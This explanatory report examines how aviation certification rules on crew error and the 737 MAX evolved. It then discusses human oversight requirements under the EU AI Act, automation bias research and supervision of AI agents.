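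The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not oppose delegation in general. It recommended looking for ways to make the process less bureaucratic, so that it did not stop people from sharing important information. The FAA's decision to limit delegation under the crew-error rule was a sensible precaution, but it left more work to the FAA's own specialists, who were already in short supply.

### The 2020 reform law

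Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Three of its provisions deal directly with human factors expertise:

- **Delegation.** For critical features of an airliner's design, the FAA may not delegate a finding of compliance until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human factors. Routine tasks are exempt.
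- **Project teams.** When a company applies for a type certificate for a new airliner, the FAA must convene a team of experts from several fields, including human factors, to coordinate the review and give advice.
- **Hiring.** The law authorized $27 million a year for fiscal years 2021 to 2023 to recruit and retain technical staff, including human factors specialists.

The delegation provision responds most directly to what went wrong with MCAS. Under the 1993 order, managers were supposed to consider human factors but could decide how. The law requires the FAA to take a specific step before it delegates a critical finding. The second provision is close to what the 1996 team wanted in Knowledge-10, though the experts advise on the project and may not perform all six duties.

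Both provisions give the FAA's human factors specialists more work, and the hiring provision may not supply enough of them. It authorizes spending, but Congress has to provide the money in a separate step. The FAA also had to divide the funds among engineers, safety inspectors, software experts and others, and the law set no minimum number of human factors specialists.

### Manufacturers' own specialists

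The FAA may need fewer specialists because manufacturers now employ more of their own. A specialist on the design team can fix a confusing mode before the FAA sees it, which is cheaper and more reliable than catching it during certification. In 1996, the FAA team visited four aircraft manufacturers and found that none gave its designers a comprehensive set of written principles for human-centered design. Two of the four wrote one soon afterwards. By 2013, according to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, the larger manufacturers had brought human factors into every stage of design.

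The same group found that smaller companies had made less progress. In Finding 16, it reported that some had no human factors specialists, or called them in only when a problem appeared late in the design. Some relied on test pilots or on the company that supplied the cockpit electronics. Several airlines said the manufacturer of their aircraft could not explain how parts of the cockpit were meant to work, and had referred them to the electronics supplier. Smaller manufacturers also had trouble finding good advice and often asked the group where to get it.

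In Finding 17, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported that companies and regulators disagreed on who counted as a human factors specialist. Some required formal training in a field such as experimental psychology or industrial engineering. Others accepted experience as a pilot or in flight testing, so a company's "human factors team" could be mostly the test pilots whose judgment the specialists were supposed to supplement. Every manufacturer told the group that its design teams included people with human factors expertise, but the group saw large differences in how much authority these people had. Some design decisions still reflected how an engineer understood the system rather than how a crew would use it. The group thought this probably contributed to pilots' difficulty in understanding autopilot modes.

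These findings came from interviews and the experience of the group's members, some of whom worked for manufacturers. They show the kinds of problem that existed but are less useful for estimating how many companies had them. With the 737 MAX, a large manufacturer also got human factors badly wrong. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported that Boeing gave human factors too little consideration, given their importance to safety, and did not get enough input from pilots on the design and operation of its aircraft.

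## What did the delay cost?

For an earlier crew-error rule to have prevented a particular accident, four things would have to be true:

1. The manufacturer applied for approval of the aircraft after the rule took effect.
2. The rule covered the feature that later misled the crew. This is uncertain when a new model is a modified version of an old one.
3. The manufacturer or the FAA noticed the problem and changed the design because of the rule.
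4. The change was enough to prevent the accident.

The first two depend on dates and on the law about modified aircraft, so they are the easiest to check.

### The changed product rule

Most new airliner models are modified versions of older ones. The manufacturer fits new engines or lengthens the fuselage, then asks the FAA to amend the existing type certificate instead of issuing a new one. The Boeing 737 is an extreme case. The FAA approved the first model, the 737-100, on December 15, 1967. The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet A16WE* (2005) lists eleven series on the same certificate, and EASA (2025) also covers the 737-100 through the 737 MAX on one data sheet.

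Section 21.101 of the federal regulations, known as the changed product rule, determines which requirements a modified aircraft must meet. It took its modern form in June 2000 with the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. The FAA was responding to a trend toward fewer completely new designs and more repeatedly changed ones.

The basic principle is strict. The change, and any area it affects, must meet the rules in force on the date of the application. But the current text, in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, lets the applicant use an earlier version of a rule in four situations:

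- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question.
- Meeting the newer rule would not contribute materially to safety.
- Meeting the newer rule would be impractical, which the FAA takes to mean that the cost would be out of proportion to the safety benefit.

The earlier version cannot be older than the one already in the aircraft's type certificate. This limit protects passengers when a rule has an earlier version. For example, an aircraft excused from the 2010 alerting rule may still have to meet the 1977 one. Section 25.1302, the crew-error rule, had no earlier version, so for crew error, an aircraft excused from it has to meet only the scattered provisions that the FAA team found inadequate in 1996.

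The FAA must consider each change together with the changes before it, which should stop a manufacturer from dividing a major redesign into small steps. The 2000 version of the rule required applicants to show that the whole "changed product" complied. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) narrowed this requirement to the change and the areas it affects.

This approach works better for a stronger wheel or a new seat than for a cockpit, where a new function may confuse pilots because of how it interacts with an old display. The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel found in 2019 that the process handled separate changes well but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or human factors. The FAA's guidance on when a change is large enough to need a new certificate dealt mainly with the aircraft's structure and did not count new software or new crew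 duties.

### Which airliners could an earlier rule have covered?

The table lists some of the main airliners the FAA approved between 1996 and 2013. The last column shows whether a US crew-error rule would have applied to each if it had taken effect in 1998, about the earliest possible date.

| Airliner | FAA approval | Type of certificate | Would a 1998 rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-700 and 737-800 | 1997 and 1998 | Amended (737) | No |
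| Boeing 757-300 | 1999 | Amended (757) | No |
| Boeing 717 | 1999 | Amended (DC-9) | No |
| Boeing 767-400ER | 2000 | Amended (767) | No |
| Embraer 170 | 2004 | New | Yes |
| Airbus A380 | 2006 | New | Yes |
| Boeing 747-8 | 2011 | Amended (747) | In part |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | New | Yes |

Embraer and Airbus applied for their new designs in 1999, and Boeing applied for the 787 in 2003. These applications and the one for the 747-8 all came before Europe adopted its crew-error rule in 2006 or 2007. So none of the aircraft in the table had to meet a general crew-error rule by default, in either the United States or Europe.

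Some of these aircraft may have met the standard anyway. A manufacturer can choose to comply with a later rule, and the FAA can raise the same questions in an issue paper, which it does not normally publish. When the FAA issued its own rule in 2013, it said manufacturers already complied with the European standard or intended to. Garmin's complaint that very few applicants had truly complied is more believable because any compliance for these aircraft would have been voluntary or negotiated.

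A 1998 rule would have applied in full to only three of these designs. None of the three had had a fatal crash by the end of 2013, so the rule could not have reduced deaths in them during those years. It might have improved their cockpits and prevented minor incidents.

The Embraer 190, a longer relative of the 170, was certified separately in 2005 and had two fatal crashes in that period. At Yichun, China, in August 2010, the crew descended too low in fog without seeing the runway. The second crash was in Namibia in November 2013. Investigators concluded that the captain had crashed the aircraft deliberately, and the crew-error rule excludes malicious acts.

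### The certification of the 737 MAX

Boeing applied for approval of the 737-8, the first MAX model, on June 30, 2012. The FAA issued the crew-error rule ten months later, so the rule did not apply by default. An application to change an airliner is valid for five years, after which the manufacturer must choose a later date and meet the rules in force on that date. The FAA approved the 737-8 on March 8, 2017, less than four months before the application would have expired.

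The MAX is weaker evidence that the delay mattered than the dates suggest, because § 25.1302 became part of its certification basis even though the rule took effect after Boeing applied. Manufacturers can elect to meet such later rules, and Boeing did so for certain rules, apparently including this one. If the FAA had adopted the rule when Europe did, it would have been in force for about five years when Boeing applied.

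The data sheet for the MAX lists exceptions for about 40 rules but not for § 25.1302, which should mean that the rule applied to the entire aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that it had been "only partially applied". Boeing did not identify MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down in both crashes, as subject to the rule, so nobody assessed its compliance. Nobody designed human factors tests for it either. The FAA's circular did not explain how to apply the rule to one changed part of an older cockpit, and the panel asked the agency to clarify this.

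The alerting rule, § 25.1322, better shows what an earlier date would have achieved, because it had been in force for eighteen months when Boeing applied. The MAX still met only parts of it. It complied with the general requirement that alerts be noticeable and understandable, and with the requirements on color and on ranking alerts by urgency, at least for warnings and cautions. The panel's list of applicable paragraphs omits paragraph (d), which requires a design to minimize the effects of false and nuisance alerts. The crews in both crashes faced several misleading alerts.

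The data sheet did not make clear which parts of the alerting rule applied, and the panel needed considerable background knowledge to work this out. The panel also treated the gaps as further evidence that § 25.1302 could not have applied in full, because the two rules depend on each other.

In this case, the exceptions to the rules and the way people applied them mattered more than the dates. The alerting rule took effect in time but did not fully apply, and the crew-error rule was nominally included even though it came too late.

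### Would full compliance have caught MCAS?

The changed product rule directed attention away from one of the main hazards, a fault in the sensor that MCAS relied on. Boeing had not changed the sensor, and MCAS did not affect it, so the sensor was outside "the change and areas affected by the change". The panel recommended that the FAA also examine areas that affect a change.

The FAA might have caught the problem without any new rule. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer to change how heavy the control column felt, a use not anticipated in the regulations. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have required an issue paper, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, as it had at Nagoya in 1994. But information about MCAS had gone to separate groups in fragments, and the FAA had few human factors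 specialists to put them together.

Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions is another reason to doubt that an earlier rule would have been enough. It assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognize a fault and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so the expected movement was:

0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

Boeing considered this small enough for a pilot to overcome. The three-second figure dates back at least to the FAA's 1968 autopilot circular, and the guidance that replaced it still had test pilots wait three seconds after recognizing a fault. The panel could find no study supporting these times. A NASA study of airline pilots found that they took substantially longer, even when they expected something to go wrong. The FAA had updated its autopilot rule and guidance but kept a doubtful assumption about how quickly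 pilots react.

The delay could still plausibly have contributed indirectly. With six more years of practice, FAA and Boeing staff might have settled how the crew-error rule applied to modified cockpits, and someone might have thought to include MCAS. But Boeing could also have obtained an exception, as the alerting rule shows.

The panel did blame slow rulemaking directly in one case, which concerned a different rule, § 25.1309, on system safety. An advisory working group had recommended changes to that rule in the early 2000s, but the FAA had still not adopted them in 2019. The panel found that the delay allowed applicants to use "geriatric guidance" when assessing the safety of complex systems, and it wanted the FAA to speed up the change. This is better evidence that delay did harm than anything in the panel's findings on § 25.1302, though the panel did not claim that the newer guidance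 would have prevented the crashes.

### Later MAX models

After the crashes, Congress tried to remove the exception for old cockpits through the 2020 reform law. FLYING magazine reported that aircraft would need modern crew alerting systems to be approved after December 27, 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 as the deadline approached.

Congress then exempted both models from the full upgrade. AIN's *Appropriations Deal Eases Boeing's Max Cert Burden* (2022) describes an amendment to a spending bill that required smaller changes instead, including another way to monitor the wing's angle to the air. Boeing also had to pay to retrofit the older MAX models within three years after the MAX 10's approval. Relatives of people killed in the crashes accused Congress of putting Boeing's profits before safety.

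On August 3, 2026, the FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 under an amended type certificate. It first required updates to the alerting system and flight-control software. Boeing was still adding models to the same certificate more than 58 years after the 737-100, even though Congress had passed a law specifically to modernize their alerts.

### Accidents involving modes

Three accidents show why an earlier rule would often have made no difference.

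On February 25, 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report describes how a faulty radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed minus eight feet while the aircraft was still well above the ground. The autothrottle switched to "retard flare", the mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown, and the mode annunciation read "RETARD". The aircraft had been above the normal descent path, so the crew expected low thrust for a while, which helped to hide the problem. The pilots did not react to the falling airspeed until the stall warning activated, when they were too low to recover. The same fault had occurred twice in the aircraft's previous eight landings, but those crews had dealt with it.

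A crew-error review might find this kind of design weakness. The automation acted on one bad reading, changed mode without a command, and announced the change with a single word. But the FAA approved the 737-800 in March 1998, so a rule issued that year would have come too late. When the FAA (2016) set special conditions for the MAX, it described an underlying certification basis that included amendments to Part 25 only up to number 77, from 1992, with exceptions. The FAA added the crew-error rule about two decades after that amendment.

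On July 6, 2013, four days after the US rule took effect, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall at San Francisco, and three people died. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report, the aircraft was too high on the approach, and the pilot selected flight level change, one of the descent modes described in the 1996 report. The control panel was set to a higher altitude, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. The autothrottle then went into "HOLD", a mode that does not control airspeed. The pilots did not realize this, and the aircraft became dangerously slow.

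The board faulted the crew's flying and monitoring, but it also found that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training did not explain the automation's complexities well enough, which made a mode error more likely. The 777 was already in service when the FAA team studied it in 1996, so no certification rule that resulted from the study could have covered its original design.

An earlier crew-error rule might have improved the design of the 787. Before the FAA approved the aircraft, one of the agency's test pilots had raised concerns about autothrottle behavior similar to the 777's. The FAA accepted the design, and Boeing added an explanation to the manual. A rule already in force would have given the test pilot a stronger case, though the 777 would not have changed.

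In the third accident, in October 2004, a Pinnacle Airlines regional jet crashed at Jefferson City, Missouri, killing the two pilots, the only people aboard. They had climbed to 41,000 feet in vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb and can let airspeed fall when the engines lack the power to maintain both. The safety board called this use of the mode a misuse of automation. Airlines had been flying the type since the early 1990s, so this design was also too old.

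The FAA could have ordered changes to aircraft already in service, which a rule for new designs could not require. The 1996 team had recommended reviewing existing autopilots for hazardous behavior, and such a review could have found problems on the 777 or the early 737s.

### How common were mode errors by 2013?

In October 2006, Lacagnina (2006) reported that the FAA and the industry had begun a study to update the 1996 report. Kathy Abbott, one of the study's leaders, said that training had improved but was still inconsistent. The group expected to finish in about 30 months. It published its report in September 2013, almost seven years later, using only accident reports available by July 2009. Its accident data therefore exclude the Amsterdam crash, whose final report came out in 2010, and the San Francisco crash.

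The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group used four main sets of data.

| Data | Sample | Findings on modes |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reports | 26 | Mode selection errors in 27%, but elsewhere the report counts only two |
| Reports on major incidents | 20 | No mode selection errors identified |
| Voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System | 734 | Several kinds of error in vertical and lateral modes |
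| Flights watched by trained observers | 9,155 | Use of modes contributed to over 40% of poor or marginal ratings for automation in the climb and descent phases |

The two accident figures do not match, since 27% of 26 accidents is seven, while two would be about 8%. The group classified "mode selection was incorrect" and "mode selection error" separately, so the figures may come from different categories, but it did not explain the difference. The safest conclusion is that mode errors played a part in a minority of these accidents.

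The 40% figure for observed flights comes from more than 2,200 written accounts of flights on which crews had used automation either especially well or badly. Trouble with modes was common in the accounts of bad use, but the figure does not mean that crews made mode errors on 40% of all flights.

Some of the mistakes pilots reported making were simple, such as changing the heading instead of the airspeed. In others, the pilot misunderstood the automation. One crew selected open descent while already following the radio beam to the runway, and the aircraft left the beam.

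The group's finding that mode confusion errors "continue to occur" is well supported, but its data cannot establish whether they had become more or less common since 1996. The group chose accidents and incidents that involved control of the flight path, so the rate of mode errors across all flights cannot be calculated from them, and there is no matching sample from 1996 for comparison. Accident investigators may also miss these errors because they often cannot establish what a pilot intended.

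### Why did flying get safer anyway?

The group also reported that the accident rate was the lowest it had ever been. Aviation therefore became much safer while mode confusion remained a problem and the crew-error rule was unfinished. Part of the fall in the accident rate must have had nothing to do with automation, since accidents have many causes. Training, warning systems and safety reporting probably helped reduce accidents that did involve automation.

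Many airlines gave mode awareness more attention in their training and procedures, and some required pilots to call out every mode change. This helped only partly, as observers found that crews could make all the correct callouts and still become confused. The crews who avoided trouble thought ahead about what each mode would do and discussed it in more detail than the procedures required. Several airlines thought their focus on modes had led pilots to pay too little attention to where the aircraft was going.

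Training on the flight management system was still weak. In a 2011 Boeing survey of airline pilots, 61% said they repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with it in their first six months on a new type, and only 25% felt training had prepared them adequately. For 62%, it took three to twelve months of airline flying to become comfortable with the system, not much better than the year Abbott had described in 1996.

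The group credited terrain warning systems, which the FAA had required in 2000, and new approach procedures that guide the aircraft down a steady path with significantly reducing crashes into terrain. The warning systems can alert a crew that has descended too fast toward a mountain, but they do not stop a pilot from choosing the wrong mode. They offer much less protection against low airspeed near the runway, the problem at Amsterdam and San Francisco, because an aircraft about to land is supposed to be close to the ground.

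**Voluntary safety programs.** Airlines expanded programs in which pilots report their own mistakes, and the group found that using this data had brought substantial safety benefits. For example, when the FAA introduced new departure routes at Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth, pilots' reports of flying off course rose sharply. The FAA withdrew the routes to deal with the problems, and the reports fell. A certification rule might have taken years to affect the aircraft using those airports.

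These measures covered the existing fleet, which the crew-error rule could not. They probably saved more lives between 1996 and 2013 than an earlier rule would have. But they mostly helped crews cope with confusing automation, and pilots had to keep learning to work around the same designs.

### How large was the cost?

The delay probably caused few deaths before 2013, and possibly none. The designs in the Amsterdam, San Francisco and Jefferson City accidents were too old for a 1998 rule to cover. Among the newer designs, the A380, the 787 and the Embraer 170 had no fatal crashes in that period, and investigators did not attribute the Embraer 190's two crashes to a confusing cockpit. This estimate assumes a 1998 rule, which is much earlier than the FAA could realistically have written one, given how long the working group needed to agree on a draft.

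The delay's death toll after 2013 is much less certain because of the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. If an earlier rule would have increased the chance of preventing both crashes by just one percentage point, the expected toll of the delay would be about three and a half lives, more than died at San Francisco. The real figure could be zero, since MCAS escaped review under a rule that was supposed to apply. It could also be higher if several more years of experience would have led someone to test MCAS with ordinary pilots.

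The delay also affected cockpit quality in ways that accident counts do not measure. Manufacturers designed the A380, the 787 and the Embraer 170 under no general requirement to show that their cockpits helped crews avoid and manage errors. Airliners often fly for more than 20 years, and later models may reuse their cockpit designs, so any weakness that an earlier review would have removed could remain in service for decades.

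## What do rules on human oversight of AI require, and does oversight work?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The company that develops such a system, the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The organization that uses it, the deployer, must assign people to oversee it. High-risk systems include many that sort job applicants, judge creditworthiness or help border officials, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts.

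These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the oversight requirement. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page in its online guide to the Act, gives the text as of July 27, 2026. Suppose a provider sells a system that scores job applicants, and a recruiter at another company uses the scores to decide whom to interview.

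**Paragraph 1** requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A system that shows the recruiter only a ranked list, with no way to see an applicant's details, would probably not meet this requirement.

Under **Paragraph 2**, oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. It must also deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse, which here might include using the scores to choose which existing employees to lay off.

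Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of the scoring system could make it display a reason for each score, and could tell deployers to have a recruiter read a sample of rejected applications every week.

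**Paragraph 4** lists five things that the overseer must be able to do.

| Point | The overseer must be able to | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know which kinds of job the provider tested it on, and notice if one group's scores suddenly fall |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Remember that a score of 92 may be wrong |
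| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether 92 is a probability, a rank or something else |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview an applicant whom the system rejected |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Suspend the scoring without losing applications |

The provider has to make these possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it can argue that a simple system needs less. Some systems are also much easier to stop safely than others. A recruiter can switch off the scoring and read the applications, but a system that stops halfway through moving money or controlling a machine may do damage. This is presumably why the text requires a safe state as well as a stop button.

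Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are among the settings where a false match could do the most harm, but the EU or a member state can lift the requirement there if it considers two checks disproportionate.

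A provider cannot avoid these duties by having a person make the final decision. Human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it doesn't affect whether the system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

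### Automation bias and the meaning of "effective"

Point (b) refers to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Researchers had documented this tendency in aviation long before the AI Act. It is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and the legislative history contains no explanation of why lawmakers chose it.

Laux and Ruschemeier argued in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers in a way that does not match its causes. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias. But whether a recruiter checks a score also depends on workload, training and the consequences of disagreeing with the system, all of which the employer controls. The Act does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to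 support them. Even so, a provider's prominent warning about over-reliance could have little effect on a recruiter who has two minutes for each application.

Awareness is also a weak requirement, because a person can know about automation bias and still be affected by it, just as a driver can know that tiredness is dangerous and still fall asleep.

The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 is the harder problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is effective, when overseers recognize their own automation bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough. It also says that testing compliance will probably be complex. A regulator can easily check that a stop button exists, but finding out whether people would press it in time requires testing them on the system while deliberately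 making it fail.

In July 2026 the EU also relaxed a related duty on AI literacy, which covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, but under the amended Article 4 they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems is stricter, but the EU postponed that part of the Act.

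### The missing standard

The EU leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects they are to cover. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard, and it assesses the result. If the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method must itself show that the method is good enough.

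The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and it is not specific to any sector. The same standard would therefore have to work for both the hiring system and a medical device.

Its table of contents appears in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and shows how the drafters have broken the problem down. They sort oversight into three categories:

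- Retrospective review, in which a person checks outputs afterwards.
- Alert-triggered intervention, in which the person acts when something prompts them to.
- Continuous monitoring, in which the person watches the system as it runs.

The draft also has clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, on overload, and on what to do when it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. The last matters because some systems act faster than anyone can follow. Separate clauses cover disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state.

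One clause of the draft covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than Article 14, which calls only for awareness of it. The clause could turn the requirement into something a provider has to measure. But the draft covers automation bias in one page, compared with about two for biometric identification. One page is enough to require a test, but probably not enough to specify what the test should involve and what result would count as a failure.

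DIN, the German standards body, announced that the public could comment on the German edition from August 7 to October 7, 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standard as still under development. The EU got its first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it covers the quality management systems that providers need under Article 17. EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 14.

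The standards bodies have tried to speed up. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure that lets them publish an AI standard without the usual formal vote if the public enquiry on the draft has a positive result. They will deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. The first edition of a standard may therefore contain faults that commenters have already pointed out, and providers would design products around it. CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that the Commission had stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue" standards.

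There are also complaints about who writes the standards and how. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent. The Ombudsman made the request to the Commission because it had given standards bodies the task of writing them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The standards will largely determine what a provider has to do in practice, so people affected by high-risk systems have an interest in how the drafters reach their decisions.

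In the meantime, providers can use a guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. An international standard on human oversight is also in preparation, and DIN's *Information technology* (2025) invited comments on a draft until February 16, 2026. Neither the guide nor the standard provides the legal presumption.

### The postponement

The EU changed the dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it on July 8, 2026, and it entered into force on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

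| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Products and safety components under Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The reasons are in the regulation's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the legal text. Recital 40 cites the late arrival of standards and other guidance, and delays in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the Act. Lawmakers thought that keeping the original date would risk the duties not being applied effectively and could significantly increase costs. They also wanted to prevent authorities in different countries from interpreting the requirements differently.

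These concerns are reasonable, because a provider that guessed in 2026 what "effectively" meant might have had to redesign its product when the standard appeared. But until the new dates, people scored or identified by a high-risk system will not have the protection of Article 14, although other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, may give them some.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates do not depend on when the standards are published, so companies should not count on another extension. If the oversight standard is late again, Article 14 will apply without it, unless lawmakers amend the Act a second time.

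Many systems already in use will not have to comply even then. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities are treated more strictly. Recital 39 applies this to a type and model rather than to individual copies. If the provider sells one copy of its hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model for years without meeting Article 14, much as a manufacturer can keep building an airliner under old rules.

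This gives providers a reason to launch products before the deadline and to avoid major changes afterwards. The exemption may matter less for software than for aircraft because providers update software often, but that depends on which updates count as significant.

The Omnibus may also narrow Article 14 for some products. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equal or better protection. It may then limit the AI Act's requirements for those products, including the oversight requirement, but only if the overall level of protection does not fall.

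### AI in aviation

The AI Act mostly does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes detailed rules under the EU's aviation law, while leaving the existing certification system in place. According to Recital 44 of the Omnibus, lawmakers had to correct the original Act because it had not amended all the relevant articles of the aviation law. The content of Article 14 will therefore reach cockpits through EASA, which already certifies them.

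The accounts below of EASA's guidance, research on overseers and Ben Green's critique are based on general knowledge of those works rather than a fresh reading, so readers should check the details and figures before relying on them.

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It sorts AI applications by how they share work with people:

- At Level 1, the AI assists a person, for example by suggesting a diversion airport.
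- At Level 2, the person and the AI work as a team. EASA separates cooperation, in which the AI carries out tasks toward a goal that the person has set, from collaboration, in which the two share an understanding of the situation and can adjust the plan together.
- At Level 3, the AI makes decisions and acts with limited human supervision or none.

The paper gives guidance for the first two levels. Applicants should show that the AI's explanations suit the user's task and arrive in time to be useful. The guidance also includes objectives for how the person and the AI communicate. It is considerably more specific than Article 14, partly because EASA knows who the users will be. A provider of general software may have to design for overseers whose training and working conditions it can hardly predict.

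In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications and guidance on AI trustworthiness, with comments open until February 2026. The proposal was EASA's first regulatory step in response to the AI Act, and it combined human factors and the technical assurance of machine learning in one set of requirements. EASA intended it as a general framework and planned a later proposal to adapt it to particular fields of aviation.

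### Do people catch the errors?

Oversight can make results worse as well as better, because an overseer may reject outputs that were right. It reduces the number of errors only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, d is the share of those errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and f is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. An overseer who catches half of the errors removes 25, but wrongly overturning 4% of the 950 correct decisions adds 38, so the total rises from 50 to 63. To reduce the total, this overseer would have to wrongly overturn less than about 2.6% of the correct decisions. This becomes harder as the system gets more accurate.

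Counting errors like this assumes that they all do equal harm. An overseer who catches the few disastrous ones may be worth having even if the total number of errors goes up.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which has also advised on the standards for the AI Act, ran an experiment similar to the hiring example. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system's recommendations as the fair one's, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although the participants' own biases still affected them.

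In interviews afterwards, participants indicated that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. Better explanations of the scores would not have solved that problem. The setting was artificial, since participants had no colleagues to consult and no real applicants to meet. But the result is a problem for Article 14, because discrimination is one of the main risks that oversight of hiring and lending systems is supposed to catch. An overseer who sees one rejected applicant at a time may also have no way to notice a pattern of discrimination.

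Training does not necessarily solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. They scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the other doctors. These averages cover all six cases, so the effect on the three cases with faulty advice was probably larger. The sample was small, and doctors might have been more careful with real patients.

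Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better at the task than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. This suggests that oversight will work best where the overseer could have done the job without the AI, and that it may get weaker as AI systems become better at the job than their overseers.

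### Supervising agents

In these experiments, a person looked at one recommendation and accepted or rejected it. AI agents are harder to supervise because they work toward a goal in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. An early mistake can affect every later step, and a person who approves the steps one at a time may see nothing wrong with any of them.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic published data on how people supervise its coding agent. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

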